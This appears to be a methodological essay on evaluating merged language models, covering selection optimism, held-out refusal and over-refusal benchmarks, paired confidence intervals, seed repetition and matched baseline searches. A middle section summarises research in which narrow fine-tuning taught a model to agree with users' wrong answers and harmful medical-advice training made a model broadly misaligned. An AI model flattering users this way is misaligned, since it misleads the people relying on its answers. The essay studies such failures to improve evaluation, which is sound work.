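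A fitted curve also introduces selection optimism. SLIM picks the point where its quadratic predicts the highest score, so it tends to pick a point where the prediction is too high. It predicted averages of 68.3 on Gemma and 58.0 on Llama for the chosen merges, but they scored 66.2 and 56.6 when built and tested on the selection benchmarks. Errors on individual abilities were much larger, and the predicted refusal rate on Gemma was nearly 12 points too high. An experimenter who uses a fitted curve should never publish its predicted peak. The measured score is better to report, but it still comes from the selection benchmarks.

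Jeong and colleagues rescored the winners of two other searches on different machines, and the averages moved by at most 0.4 points. They point out that measuring again on the same items shows the measurements are reproducible but doesn't remove the selection optimism, so they base their main conclusions on the held-out benchmarks.

### Held-out refusals and over-refusal

A held-out benchmark can miss the same failures as the one used for selection. HarmBench and the 749 WildGuardTest prompts consist only of harmful requests, so neither can measure over-refusal. The same classifier also identified refusals on both, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both results.

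Jeong and colleagues therefore gave the final merges 940 harmless prompts. SLIM's merge refused 5.6% of them on Gemma and 16.3% on Llama, where its average rate was the highest of the 11 methods compared. They then recalculated the held-out average with a safety score that gives equal weight to refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. On Llama, this changed SLIM's 1.6-point lead over the 200-merge evolutionary search to a 2.0-point deficit, though SLIM still ranked first among the methods limited to 36 merges. With safety left out of the average, it fell to third of the 11. The team discloses that it added the over-refusal check after seeing the rankings without safety.

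Another of their experiments shows how badly a sweep scored only on refusals could go wrong. They multiplied all of SLIM's coefficients by a common factor. On Gemma, a factor of 3 raised the refusal rate on HarmBench from 84% to 98%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72% to 32%. On Llama, the same factor left the refusal rate at about 81% but reduced maths and coding scores to almost zero. If refusals had been the only score, a factor of 3 would have been chosen for both models, and a held-out set of harmful prompts might well have confirmed the choice.

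### Selecting on different tasks altogether

He et al. tuned the merging methods on different tasks from the ones they reported, because most of the benchmarks they wanted to report have no separate validation data. For instruction following they used data similar to IFEval, and for coding they used CoNaLa. For maths they used science and maths questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For multilingual understanding they used LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage. For safety they used WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic harmful and harmless prompts.

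When coefficients are chosen on one kind of task and tested on another, a gain is free of selection bias and is also evidence that the coefficients transfer. But a poor result is hard to interpret. If a method tuned on LAMBADA does badly on multilingual questions, the method may be weak, or LAMBADA may have favoured the wrong coefficients. Adding a small validation set of separate multilingual questions would help to show which.

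The separation is also less complete than the list of names suggests. MMLU, which was used for tuning, is also used to test what merged models forget, and a translated version is one of the multilingual benchmarks. Unless the tuning questions came from a different part of MMLU, some of them were also reporting questions. The safety experts had also trained on WildJailbreak. A merge with only a small share of the safety expert might still refuse familiar prompts of that type, so tuning on them could select a share too small to make the model refuse unfamiliar ones.

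This overlap also applies to SLIM's results, because five of its eight experts on each base model come from He and colleagues. They trained the safety expert partly on WildGuardMix, a dataset from the same project as WildGuardTest. The coefficient search did not use WildGuardTest, but the safety expert's training data probably included similar prompts. An experimenter should check the reporting prompts against the training data of every source model as well as the selection prompts.

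At the other extreme, merges can be selected by their scores on a public leaderboard. Akiba and colleagues discuss Automerger, an experiment that repeatedly picked two of the top 20 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard at random and merged them. If a merge scored well enough, it joined the leaderboard and could become a parent of later merges. They predicted that this would produce merges that overfit the leaderboard's benchmarks, but they didn't test the prediction. They say Automerger's creator was more interested in gathering data about merging than in making better models.

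The prediction is plausible because people use the same benchmarks to choose the parents in every round and to report the published result. SLIM's evolutionary runs suggest that overfitting need not be severe over 200 merges, at least with more than 3,000 selection items. But a leaderboard can run for far longer, with many people searching at once, and nobody holds back prompts to measure the overfitting.

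### When both sets are too narrow

Splitting a narrow pool of prompts produces two narrow sets, and both can miss the places where a model misbehaves. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, found a similar problem with narrow training data. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples a user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at maths, but it also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. It did this on other maths questions, capital cities and medical advice as well as on divisors.

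They then tried to prevent the sycophancy with a small set of alignment examples. Examples of correcting users about divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors, but the other kinds of correction they tried, such as those about capital cities, did not. Results varied a lot between the six training seeds, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

A second experiment had a similar outcome. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on harmful medical advice, which also made it misaligned on unrelated questions. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't restore its general alignment. A more varied set of safety examples worked better, but so did penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on the original 300, so the narrow data weren't the only cause of the failure.

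These experiments used the alignment examples for training, not for choosing merges, so they don't show how often a sweep would fail in the same way. But an experimenter might choose a merge for its low sycophancy on questions about capitals, then check it on fresh questions about capitals. Both scores could look excellent while the merge still agreed with wrong answers in maths. The split would remove the selection optimism, but the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the merge had low sycophancy in general.

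Topic similarity only roughly predicts what a prompt set will cover. In a toy task, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to name a colour from a point and a trigger word, then retrained it on words for positive emotions with the colours changed. The retraining destroyed its accuracy on every other category of word. Adding examples with a single food word restored accuracy on that word but not on other foods. Adding a single random string, which has nothing to do with emotions, restored much of the accuracy on other random strings.

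An experimenter can't predict which contexts will behave alike, so the reporting set should include prompts from several. In the running example, the experimenter could add to the 400 fresh prompts harmful requests in other languages, requests spread over several turns of a conversation, and harmless medical questions that sound dangerous. The winner and the default each need a separate score on every group, because an average over all the groups could hide one where the merge fails.

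## Repeating with new seeds and putting an interval on the gain

On 400 fresh prompts, the chosen merge in the running example led the default by 2 points. A different 400 prompts would have given a different lead, and so would new answers to the same prompts or newly trained fine-tunes. An interval around the lead shows how much it might have varied, but covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation.

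### A paired interval for the running example

The keyword rule passed both merges on 258 of the 400 prompts and neither on 82. On the other 60 the results differed: the chosen merge alone passed 34 and the default alone passed 26. As in Yadav and Bottou's paired comparison, only those 60 prompts count. With a = 34, b = 26 and n = 400,

gain = (a − b)/n = 8/400 = 2 points

standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)²/n)/n = √59.84/400 = 1.9 points

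The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from about −1.8 to 5.8 points. The chosen merge could be slightly worse than the default, or better by more than the 5 points first seen in the sweep. If the two merges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 26 would occur about 37% of the time.

Treating the two scores as unpaired, as if they came from separate sets of prompts, gives a standard error of 3.2 points and an interval from −4.2 to 8.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same comparison for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, a lead has to reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level without pairing, and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging over many answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

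Published papers rarely give a and b, but a reader can often estimate the paired standard error without them. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For the running example, this rule gives 2.2 points. The actual figure is a little lower, as expected for two merges of the same fine-tunes.

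The interval should be wider when prompts share a template. Suppose the 400 prompts come from 40 templates with ten prompts each, and the differences between the merges have a correlation of 0.1 within a template. The standard error rises to 2.7 points and the interval runs from −3.2 to 7.2. To allow for this, the experimenter can use a bootstrap, drawing 40 templates at random with replacement, recalculating the lead, and repeating this a few thousand times. The interval is then the range of the middle 95% of the results.

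### How many prompts a 2-point gain needs

If the merges keep disagreeing on 15% of prompts, a measured gain of exactly 2 points needs about 1,440 prompts before its interval excludes zero. That isn't enough for planning, because a true gain of 2 points will come out below 2 about half the time. To have an 80% chance of an interval above zero, the experimenter needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²)/g²

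where g is the true gain and d is the share of prompts on which the merges disagree. For a 2-point gain this gives about 2,900 prompts.

| True gain | Prompts needed, 15% disagreement | Prompts needed, 8% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 | 6,300 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 690 |
| 5 points | 460 | 240 |

With only 400 prompts, a true gain of 2 points has about an 18% chance of producing an interval above zero, because the measured gain would have to be at least 3.8 points. If experimenters publish only gains whose intervals exclude zero, the published gains will therefore be too large, even when every prompt was fresh.

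An experimenter who can't find 2,900 suitable prompts can sample several answers to each one. Wang splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. Averaging K answers per question divides only the prediction variance by K. In Wang's paired comparisons, prediction variance was usually the larger of the two.

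Suppose variation between answers to the same prompt makes up two thirds of the variance in the running example. Five answers per prompt would cut the standard error from 1.9 to 1.3 points, and the interval for a 2-point gain would run from −0.6 to 4.6. Even unlimited answers per prompt couldn't bring the standard error below 1.1. Using the same 2,000 answers per merge on 2,000 different prompts would cut it to 0.9, so new prompts are a better use of compute when they are available.

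### What each repetition supports

Experimenters often write "averaged over five seeds" without saying what the seeds changed. A merge experiment has at least five sources of variation, and which claim the repeated runs support depends on which source they vary.

| Source of variation | What to repeat | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | New answers from the same merge to the same prompts | This merge scores about this much on these prompts |
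| Judge noise | New judgements of the same answers | The score doesn't depend on one run of the judge |
| Choice of prompts | New prompts of the same kind | This merge beats the default on prompts of this kind |
| Search seed | A new search over the same fine-tunes | The search reliably finds good coefficients for these fine-tunes |
| Fine-tuning seed | New fine-tunes, a new search and a new comparison | The recipe works on newly trained models |

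Sampling new answers is the easiest way to repeat an evaluation, and the results can vary considerably. Zhang and colleagues had one model answer about 1,000 law questions ten times with each of five prompts. For 11.6% of the question-prompt pairs, some of the ten answers were right and others wrong. But resampling doesn't test whether the questions happened to favour one model. Wang gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right and never change their answers. Every rerun would show the same 2-point lead, although a new set of 100 questions could easily move either score by 5 points.

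A keyword rule has no judge noise because it always gives the same reply the same score, but a model judge can score the same reply differently when asked again. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) offers a design for measuring this inconsistency. A judge model rated each of 1,086 pieces of creative writing five times, and two experts had also rated every piece. The variation among the five ratings measures the judge's inconsistency. The expert ratings are still necessary because a judge that repeats the same mistake will give consistent ratings.

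The best measurements of training and search noise come from ordinary machine learning. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of noise at a time on five tasks, with 200 runs for each source in the training process. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training examples caused about as much as the starting weights. Fine-tuning usually starts from the base model's weights, so a new fine-tuning seed is more like a change in example order than a change in starting weights.

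Bouthillier and colleagues then held training fixed and ran 20 separate hyperparameter searches with each of three methods. On average, the searches added as much variance as the starting weights did. One method, grid search, has no random seed, so they shifted the limits of the grid slightly instead. An experimenter could do the same with merge coefficients by starting the grid at 0.02 rather than 0.

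Saving the merged model can also change its results. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to make models ignore misleading hints. When they merged the adapters into weights stored in a 16-bit format, the results for 48 of 51 checkpoints changed by more than a tolerance they had set in advance. The experimenter should therefore score the exact file that people will use, in the same number format.

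### Repeating the whole choice for each seed

To claim that a merging recipe works, the experimenter has to repeat all of it for each seed: train the helpful and safe fine-tunes again, run the sweep on the selection prompts, fix the best coefficient, and compare the resulting merge with a default merge of the same new fine-tunes on the reporting prompts. That coefficient may well differ from seed to seed. Keeping λ = 0.65 from the first run tests whether that value transfers, which is a narrower question than whether the recipe works.

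Sharing one search across all the runs also makes their average look too certain. Any luck in that search affects every run, so averaging more runs doesn't remove it. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible in each run, including the whole search, but recognise that this takes more compute than most teams have. When they kept a single search but varied more of the other sources, their estimates came closer to the ideal ones and used a 51st of the compute the ideal ones needed.

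Suppose five complete runs of the running example give gains of 3.5, 0.5, 2.5, −1.0 and 3.0 points. The average is 1.7 and the standard deviation is 1.9. With only five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, from about −0.6 to 4.0. The experimenter should publish all five gains. Publishing only the best, 3.5 points, would about double the reported gain and reintroduce the selection optimism that the fresh prompts removed. When five equally good runs vary this much, the highest gain overstates the true gain by 2.2 points on average.

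If all five runs use the same 400 reporting prompts, they share any error from the choice of prompts, and the interval above leaves that error out. To account for several sources of variation together, Zhang and colleagues reran a prompt search on five development sets with two seeds each, then used a bootstrap that resampled the development sets, seeds and test questions. Increasing the seeds to four per set narrowed the interval on their main comparison only from 4.9 to 4.4 points, because there were still only five development sets.

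Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, give a good example of repeating the whole selection process. They study "neural thickets", the many slightly different versions of a trained model that are better at some task. They made 5,000 random changes to a model's weights, kept the versions that did well on each of two tasks, and used separate validation data to choose a pair to merge and the coefficients. If no merge improved both tasks on that data, they kept the original model. They repeated the whole process with five independent pools of random changes, for 21 pairs of tasks and six models.

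For one 3-billion-parameter model, they report the results for every pool. In each pool, the merge improved both tasks on the test data for 11 or 12 of the 21 pairs, so success didn't depend on one lucky pool. They also counted as failures to improve the cases where they had kept the original model, which gives a success rate of 53.1% across the five larger models. Leaving those cases out would have raised it to 61.1%.

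Ji and colleagues warn that the standard deviation across pools isn't a confidence interval, because the pools share test questions and many of the pairs share a task. In one of their closest comparisons, with 525 matched cases, their way of ranking candidate pairs succeeded where a simpler ranking failed 28 times, and the reverse happened 14 times. The paired formula gives a lead of 2.7 points with an interval from 0.3 to 5.1, but it assumes the 525 cases are independent. If the overlap between cases raised the standard error by 11%, the interval would reach zero. They don't claim the difference is statistically significant.

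Many merging papers use only one set of fine-tunes. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, removes from each task vector the part that overlaps with the directions other tasks use most. A merge of eight image classifiers reached 89.45% accuracy, with an interval from 89.17 to 89.75. The interval is narrow because Xia resampled 87,432 test images and the method always produces the same merge from the same fine-tunes. The interval doesn't include variation from training the fine-tunes, which Xia did only once per task.

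Xia calls this the largest gap in the evidence and lists which results depend on it. If new training runs changed the scores by a point or two, the 11.88-point lead over TIES would remain, but the 0.98-point lead over WUDI, another data-free method, and the 2.23-point lead over the best of four related methods might disappear. The 2.94-point difference in a test of why the method works would also be less secure.

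Results on a second set of fine-tunes, trained by another team, suggest that changes of this size can happen. Xia's method scored 89.20% on them, and three of the four related methods changed by at most 0.31 points, but the fourth lost 1.82 points at the same settings. Two sets are too few to estimate the spread. Testing more seeds on image models also would not have predicted the result on a language model. There, Xia's method scored 31.4 and ordinary task arithmetic scored 59.7, partly because the two methods scaled the task vectors differently.

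Teams that merge other people's models usually can't retrain them. Jeong and colleagues' three evolutionary runs, for example, repeated the search over the same eight experts. A paper that relies on such runs should limit its claim to searches over those experts.

### Correcting an interval for selection

Sometimes the only scores available are the ones used to choose the winner. An ordinary interval around the winning score then tends to be centred too high. Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 equally good candidates scored on 500 questions. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 49% of the time. Whenever it missed, the whole interval was above the true score. The intervals were wider than the scores' variation required, so they didn't miss because they were too narrow.

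In the running example, the chosen merge led the default by 5 points on the 200 selection prompts. If the merges share 80% of their noise, the standard error of that lead is about 2 points, and the ordinary interval runs from 1.0 to 9.0. This interval excludes zero, but it doesn't account for the sweep's 20 comparisons with the default. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error allowance equally among those comparisons, which widens the interval to between −1.2 and 11.2.

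The Bonferroni correction allows for every merge, even those that had no realistic chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian propose a "zoom correction" that concentrates the allowance on the serious competitors. In its simpler form, the distance r from the winner's score down to the lower end of the interval solves

0.05 = Σ_j S(max{r, (Δ_j − r)/3})

Δ_j is how far merge j scored below the winner, and S(x) is the chance that noise moves one score by more than x in either direction. The winner has Δ = 0 and contributes S(r). A merge that scored far below the winner contributes almost nothing, while one that scored close to it contributes as much as the winner, so r ranges from the ordinary 4.0 points up to the Bonferroni figure of 6.2. The interval's upper end uses Δ_j + r instead of Δ_j − r and is never further from the winner's score than the lower end, which is appropriate because luck has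 probably raised that score.

For a typical fine grid, this form of the correction gives the same lower end as the Bonferroni correction. The two differ there only if some merge trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni distance. That threshold is about 25 points in the running example, and about 8 points with 2,000 selection prompts. The correction is most useful for large prompt sets, or for grids with a few reasonable merges and many broken ones. A more exact form simulates the noise in all the scores together, and can be much tighter when the scores are highly correlated, as they usually are for merges.

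Zrnic and Fithian also use the correction to list the candidates that could truly be best. The list contains every candidate whose score is within 2r of the winner's, which is about 12 points in the running example. That could include most of the grid, in which case the sweep would have ruled out very few coefficients.

The method treats the list of candidates as fixed, so it doesn't cover an evolutionary search. Even for a fixed grid, fresh prompts work better because they give a narrower interval. The interval from the 400 reporting prompts is 7.6 points wide, compared with 12.4 for the Bonferroni interval from the sweep.

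### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN for searches that end with several finalists. It lets the experimenter use one set of fresh prompts both to choose among the finalists and to estimate how well the choice performs:

1. Finish the search on its own prompts and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Split a separate set of prompts at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
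4. Use those weights to average the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in their main experiments, and average the results.
6. Resample the prompts' contributions to that average to get an interval.

Unlike the split-half check described earlier, which picks a single winner each time, SIREN uses a soft selection rule. If candidate k scores s_k on the scoring half, its weight is

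q_k = exp(s_k/τ)/Σ_l exp(s_l/τ)

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the top candidate, and a large τ spreads it out. The weighted average is the expected score from picking one candidate at random with these probabilities. Soft weights change gradually when two close candidates swap places, which makes the interval easier to calculate. In simulations with near-ties, 95% intervals for a single hard choice contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for soft weights.

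For the interval, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much each prompt contributes to the final estimate. A prompt has a direct effect when it is in the held-out half, and an indirect one when it is in the scoring half and shifts the weights. If ψ_i is the combined contribution of prompt i, ψ̄ is the average contribution and M is the number of prompts, each bootstrap round draws a random number ζ_i from a standard normal distribution for every prompt and computes

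(1/M) Σ_i ζ_i(ψ_i − ψ̄)

The spread of the results across 2,000 such rounds gives the interval. All candidates share the same ζ_i on a given prompt, so the calculation keeps them paired. The rounds don't require repeating the search.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on prompt tuning for eleven models, using maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used two search methods and four computing budgets, which gave 176 comparisons with a default prompt. As a reference, they averaged the value of the soft selection rule over 100,000 random splits. The winner's score on the full set of questions exceeded this reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

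In 67 of the 176 comparisons, counting exact ties as wrong, using the winner's score led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default. In one search with Yi-1.5 on maths, for example, the winner scored 21.4% and the default scored 19.6%, but the reference value for the tuned prompts was 19.3%, slightly below the default.

Much of that gap comes from the soft rule. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 and scored candidates from 0 to 1, so a candidate that scored 10 points higher got only about 11% more weight. The reference was therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, which the best candidate should beat even without luck. When they compared each method with a target that matched its own selection rule, the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high, and using that score led to the right verdict in 165 of the 176 comparisons, the same number as SIREN.

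The 0.22 points probably understate the selection optimism. The experiment imitated fresh data by redrawing questions from the same table of results, and it took each prompt's average on that table as its true score. Any luck already in the table therefore counted as real quality. The inflation on new questions could be larger, but this experiment can't show by how much.

An experimenter who uses SIREN for merges should set τ low enough that the weights resemble the choice they will make. With τ = 0.01, a 5-point lead gives a merge about 150 times the weight of its rival, though the interval becomes less reliable as the rule approaches a hard choice. If the experimenter froze one merge before looking at the reporting prompts, the paired interval is enough. SIREN's interval is also conditional on the completed search and its shortlist, so a claim about new searches or newly trained fine-tunes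 still needs the full repetitions.

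## Giving the baselines the same search

Fresh prompts and a careful interval can show that a chosen merge really scores higher than a default merge, but not what produced the gain. If an experimenter tunes a new merging method and compares it with an untuned baseline, the whole lead may come from the tuning. The lead will still appear on fresh prompts, because the tuned merge really is better than the untuned one.

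### How tuning alone produces a real lead

Suppose two merging methods are equally good, meaning that the true scores of their possible settings have the same average and spread. The experimenter tries K settings of one method and keeps the winner, but runs the other at a single typical setting. As before, V_P is the variance of the true scores and V_u that of the unshared noise. If both are normal and independent from setting to setting, the winner's measured lead averages m_K√(V_P + V_u), and a share V_P/(V_P + V_u) of it is real. The expected true lead is therefore

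m_K V_P/√(V_P + V_u)

In the running example, both variances were about 2.1 squared points, so a sweep of 21 settings produces a true lead of about 1.9 points. The lead measured on the fresh prompts was 2 points. If the 21 merges had come from a new method and the default from plain linear merging, the experimenter could have credited the new method with a gain that tuning linear merging would also have produced.

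Light tuning of the baseline only partly solves this. By the same formula, the best of three settings gains 0.9 points and the best of 200 gains 2.8. A method tuned over 200 settings would therefore beat an equally good one tuned over three by about 1.9 points.

### Matching the search

The experimenter should give every method the same number of candidates, the same selection prompts and the same score, including any side condition, such as answering a minimum share of benign prompts. The experimenter then picks each method's best-scoring candidate and, without further tuning, compares these candidates on the reporting prompts.

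| Compare the new method's winner with | What a clear lead on fresh prompts supports |
|---|---|
| Each parent model | Merging was worthwhile |
| The default merge | The method and its search together beat no search |
| A simple method given the same search | The new method adds something |
| The best of equally many random settings | The search strategy adds something |

The comparison should include the parent models because a merge can perform worse than one of them, as Jeong and colleagues' equal mixture did on the held-out benchmarks.

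For the random search, the experimenter draws coefficients at random from the range the new search could use, scores the resulting merges on the selection prompts and keeps the best. The result of one random search depends partly on luck, so it's better to run several. These can reuse the same scored merges to save compute. After scoring 200 random merges, the experimenter can repeatedly draw 36 of them and take the best each time to see how well a typical 36-merge search does.

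The count should include every variant the team scored, even those it abandoned. Methods with equal counts can still use different amounts of computing time, and that difference accounted for much of ORCETRA's apparent advantage. Jeong and colleagues compared SLIM with other methods limited to 36 merges, which is a good example to follow. The search ranges matter too, because if a baseline works best at λ = 1.2 and its grid stops at 1, more candidates won't help it.

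### Comparing methods in a shared setting

*Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (Tam, Kant and colleagues, 2024) found that new merging methods typically came with their own choice of models, datasets and goals, so papers often compared methods under unequal conditions. For example, one team had merged models trained on eight language datasets, while another had used a different base model and eleven datasets. Tam and colleagues ran the same tests on eight methods and listed what each one needs, including computing time, extra data and settings to tune. They also included three baselines that papers often leave out: the original base model, models trained on a single task, and a model trained on all the tasks together.

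Tam and colleagues treat a method's sensitivity to its settings as part of its practical value. Reporting only each method's best result hides that sensitivity. Two methods might both peak at 75%, but one might stay above 74% for any λ from 0.3 to 0.8 while the other drops to 60% outside a narrow range. Someone without good data for choosing λ should prefer the first.

The choice of selection task can also favour one method over another. In their image-classification tests, methods that did better on the parent models' training tasks also tended to do better on new combinations of those skills, but in their language tests, such methods tended to do worse on new combinations. In that case, tuning every method on the parents' tasks could rank the wrong method first for new tasks.

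Later benchmarks have made comparisons more uniform. MergeBench (He et al.) runs all its methods on a common set of fine-tunes and tunes the methods on separate tasks. Gong and Xu (2026) cite a larger study that tested six methods on four language models, with twelve fine-tunes of each model and sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, one of the simplest methods, reliably improved performance. But even on a shared benchmark, the comparison is uneven if the inventors of a new method search hundreds of variants and run the baselines at the benchmark's standard settings.

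### A matched control that removed the gain

Gong and Xu ran such a control on their own system, TwistedMerge, which merges networks trained separately from scratch. These networks may have learned similar features in differently ordered hidden units, so a merging method first has to match the units. TwistedMerge checks whether the matches are consistent, meaning that following them from a unit in network A to B to C and back to A returns to the original unit. It then builds a pool of candidate merges and selects the one with the best validation accuracy.

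On 20 groups of small networks, the selected merges averaged 86.9% on test data. The rival method C²M³, which also makes the matches consistent but produces a single merge, averaged 84.8% in Gong and Xu's own implementation. Using the core of the official C²M³ code instead raised that average to 86.1% and cut the lead from 2.1 points to 0.8 (95% interval 0.3 to 1.4). A weak reimplementation of a baseline can therefore inflate a gain as much as a lack of tuning can.

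The remaining 0.8 points did not come from selection optimism, since the merge was chosen without the test data. But TwistedMerge, unlike C²M³, chose from a pool of candidates. Gong and Xu therefore built a control that selected among ordinary averages of the networks, with the same numbers of candidates and validation evaluations. They compared TwistedMerge with this control on 40 settings, grouped by ten independent training seeds.

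TwistedMerge averaged 87.07% and the control 87.26%, a difference of −0.19 points (95% interval −0.26 to −0.12), so the control was slightly but consistently better. Gong and Xu concluded that the earlier gain came from selecting within a richer pool, and that the evidence didn't support crediting their selector. The match was incomplete because they did not equalise the computing time spent building the candidates.

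In another experiment, Gong and Xu showed how much a richer pool of models can add to greedy soup, which adds models to an average one at a time and keeps each addition only if validation accuracy doesn't fall. They ran it on networks fine-tuned from a shared base, once on those models alone and once on a pool that also contained merges made by several other methods. With the same selection rule, the larger pool raised test accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval 1.9 to 2.7). This gain is useful to anyone who wants a good model, but any method with access to the pool could benefit from it.

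### When a fixed rule makes tuning unnecessary

Giving every baseline the same search takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know when a search is unnecessary. *CORAM* (Sui, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a rule for the size of a merged update. The method combines the rotations and scalings that fine-tuning applied to each part of a weight matrix, then multiplies the combined change by a single coefficient λ.

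The rule starts from the fact that averaging shrinks updates that point in different directions. If N updates have the same length L and are at right angles to one another, the squared length of their average is

(1/N²) × N L² = L²/N

The average is therefore shorter than each update by a factor of √N, and multiplying by √N restores the length. Sui and colleagues set λ = κ√N, with κ = 1.15 when the fine-tunes changed the base by similar amounts and κ = 0.5 when the amounts differ greatly. The rule needs no prompts or scores because those amounts can be measured from the weights alone.

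They tested the rule on four sets of fine-tunes, with three to five models in each. For the plain version of their method, the rule scored between 0.01 and 0.23 points below the best λ in a sweep. Across 52 versions, the largest gap was 0.89 points, and all but two were at most 0.72. The true gap is probably smaller, because choosing the best λ by its score inflates that score somewhat.

The rule loses little because the score curves are flat near their peaks, but they are steep further away. On the Gemma-2-9B fine-tunes, one version scored 54.5 at the rule's λ of 1.1 and 43.5 at 2.9. The other value of κ would have set λ to about 2.6, where the score is much lower. Choosing the right κ therefore matters far more than fine-tuning λ around the value it gives.

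The evidence for the two constants is limited. Sui and colleagues derived them from sweeps on the same sets of fine-tunes they used to test the rule. When they re-estimated κ without the Llama-3.2-3B set and then applied it to that set, the loss was 0.29 points, which is encouraging. But only Gemma-2-9B had very uneven updates, so κ = 0.5 has had no independent test.

An experimenter can check a fixed rule by scoring three merges, one at the rule's value and one on each side of it. If the scores are close, it's reasonable to keep the rule's value, even if a neighbour is slightly ahead. If one neighbour is several points better, the score may still be rising in that direction, and a full sweep is worthwhile. The same check works for other data-free defaults, such as fixing λ = 1 for TIES.

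The experimenter should check each ability separately, because a fairly steady average can hide a large change in one of them. In one comparison on Gemma-2-9B, an optional step in Sui and colleagues' method changed the scores for four abilities by less than a point each but lowered the safety score by 6.3. A classifier labelled 137 of 250 replies to safe prompts as refusals, up from 24. The two examples that Sui and colleagues print are fragments of unrelated text in several scripts rather than refusals.

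### Unequal tuning in the same paper

Sui and colleagues' comparison with other methods needs more caution than their sweep curves do. They evaluated 1,645 combinations of version and λ for their own method, CORAM. They ran the simpler methods, including task arithmetic and TIES, at MergeBench's coefficient settings, and used the best released variant of OrthoMerge, which CORAM builds on.

They also report a fairer comparison, using the plain version of CORAM for all four sets and taking λ from the rule. The table compares this setup with the best version and λ from the full search.

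| Base model | CORAM, fixed version | CORAM, best after search | OrthoMerge, best variant | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.72 | 58.21 | 57.13 | 56.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.75 | 43.48 | 42.13 | 43.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.95 | 64.38 | 63.56 | 63.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.49 | 54.99 | 54.74 | 54.57 |

After the search, CORAM leads in every row. The fixed version beats OrthoMerge in three rows and the best simpler method in two. On Gemma-2-9B, even the best version at the rule's λ scored 54.71, just below OrthoMerge, so CORAM's lead there depends on a λ sweep that OrthoMerge did not get. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their closest comparisons, on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, are within measurement noise.

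The baselines might also have gained from tuning. DARE-TIES was the best simpler method on Llama-3.2-3B, but on Gemma-2-9B it scored 39.65, below the unmerged base model's 43.29. The low score may come from a weakness in the method or from a bad coefficient for that model, and only a sweep over coefficients could show which.

### A 1% alignment gain from many variants

Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, merge checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in a single training run. They give more weight to checkpoints with lower training loss. If a checkpoint has loss ℓ and rank r, counting from zero for the lowest loss, its weight is proportional to

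p^(q^r)/ℓ

They fix q above 1 and vary the penalty factor p. A lower p puts more of the weight on the best checkpoints.

In their alignment experiment, Yu and Choi trained a small Gemma chat model on preferences for helpful and harmless replies. The score was an equally weighted average of ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The best merge scored 49.20 out of 100, compared with 48.63 for the final checkpoint and 48.72 for the last checkpoint in the merge. Both gains are about half a point, or 1.17% and 0.99% in relative terms, though the paper's text swaps the two percentages.

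Yu and Choi selected their merge on the same benchmarks they used to report its gain. They first scored equal-weight merges of the last 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 checkpoints and shortlisted the best. Then they tried wider spacing between checkpoints, shortlisted again, and varied the weights. They describe no separate test data for any of these steps. They mention at least eleven variants for this experiment, and the published gain is for the best one.

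An equal-weight merge of the same checkpoints scored 48.91, so the weighting formula added at most 0.29 points. The ToxiGen score fell slightly, from 55.53 to 55.43. The improvement came from TruthfulQA, where the model picked the single true answer 34.5% of the time, up from 33.5%, a difference of about eight questions out of 817.

The scores for different penalty factors also look noisy. The merge scored 49.20 with p = 0.7, 48.96 with 0.8 and 49.17 with 0.9. If the weighting had a real effect, the scores would probably change more smoothly.

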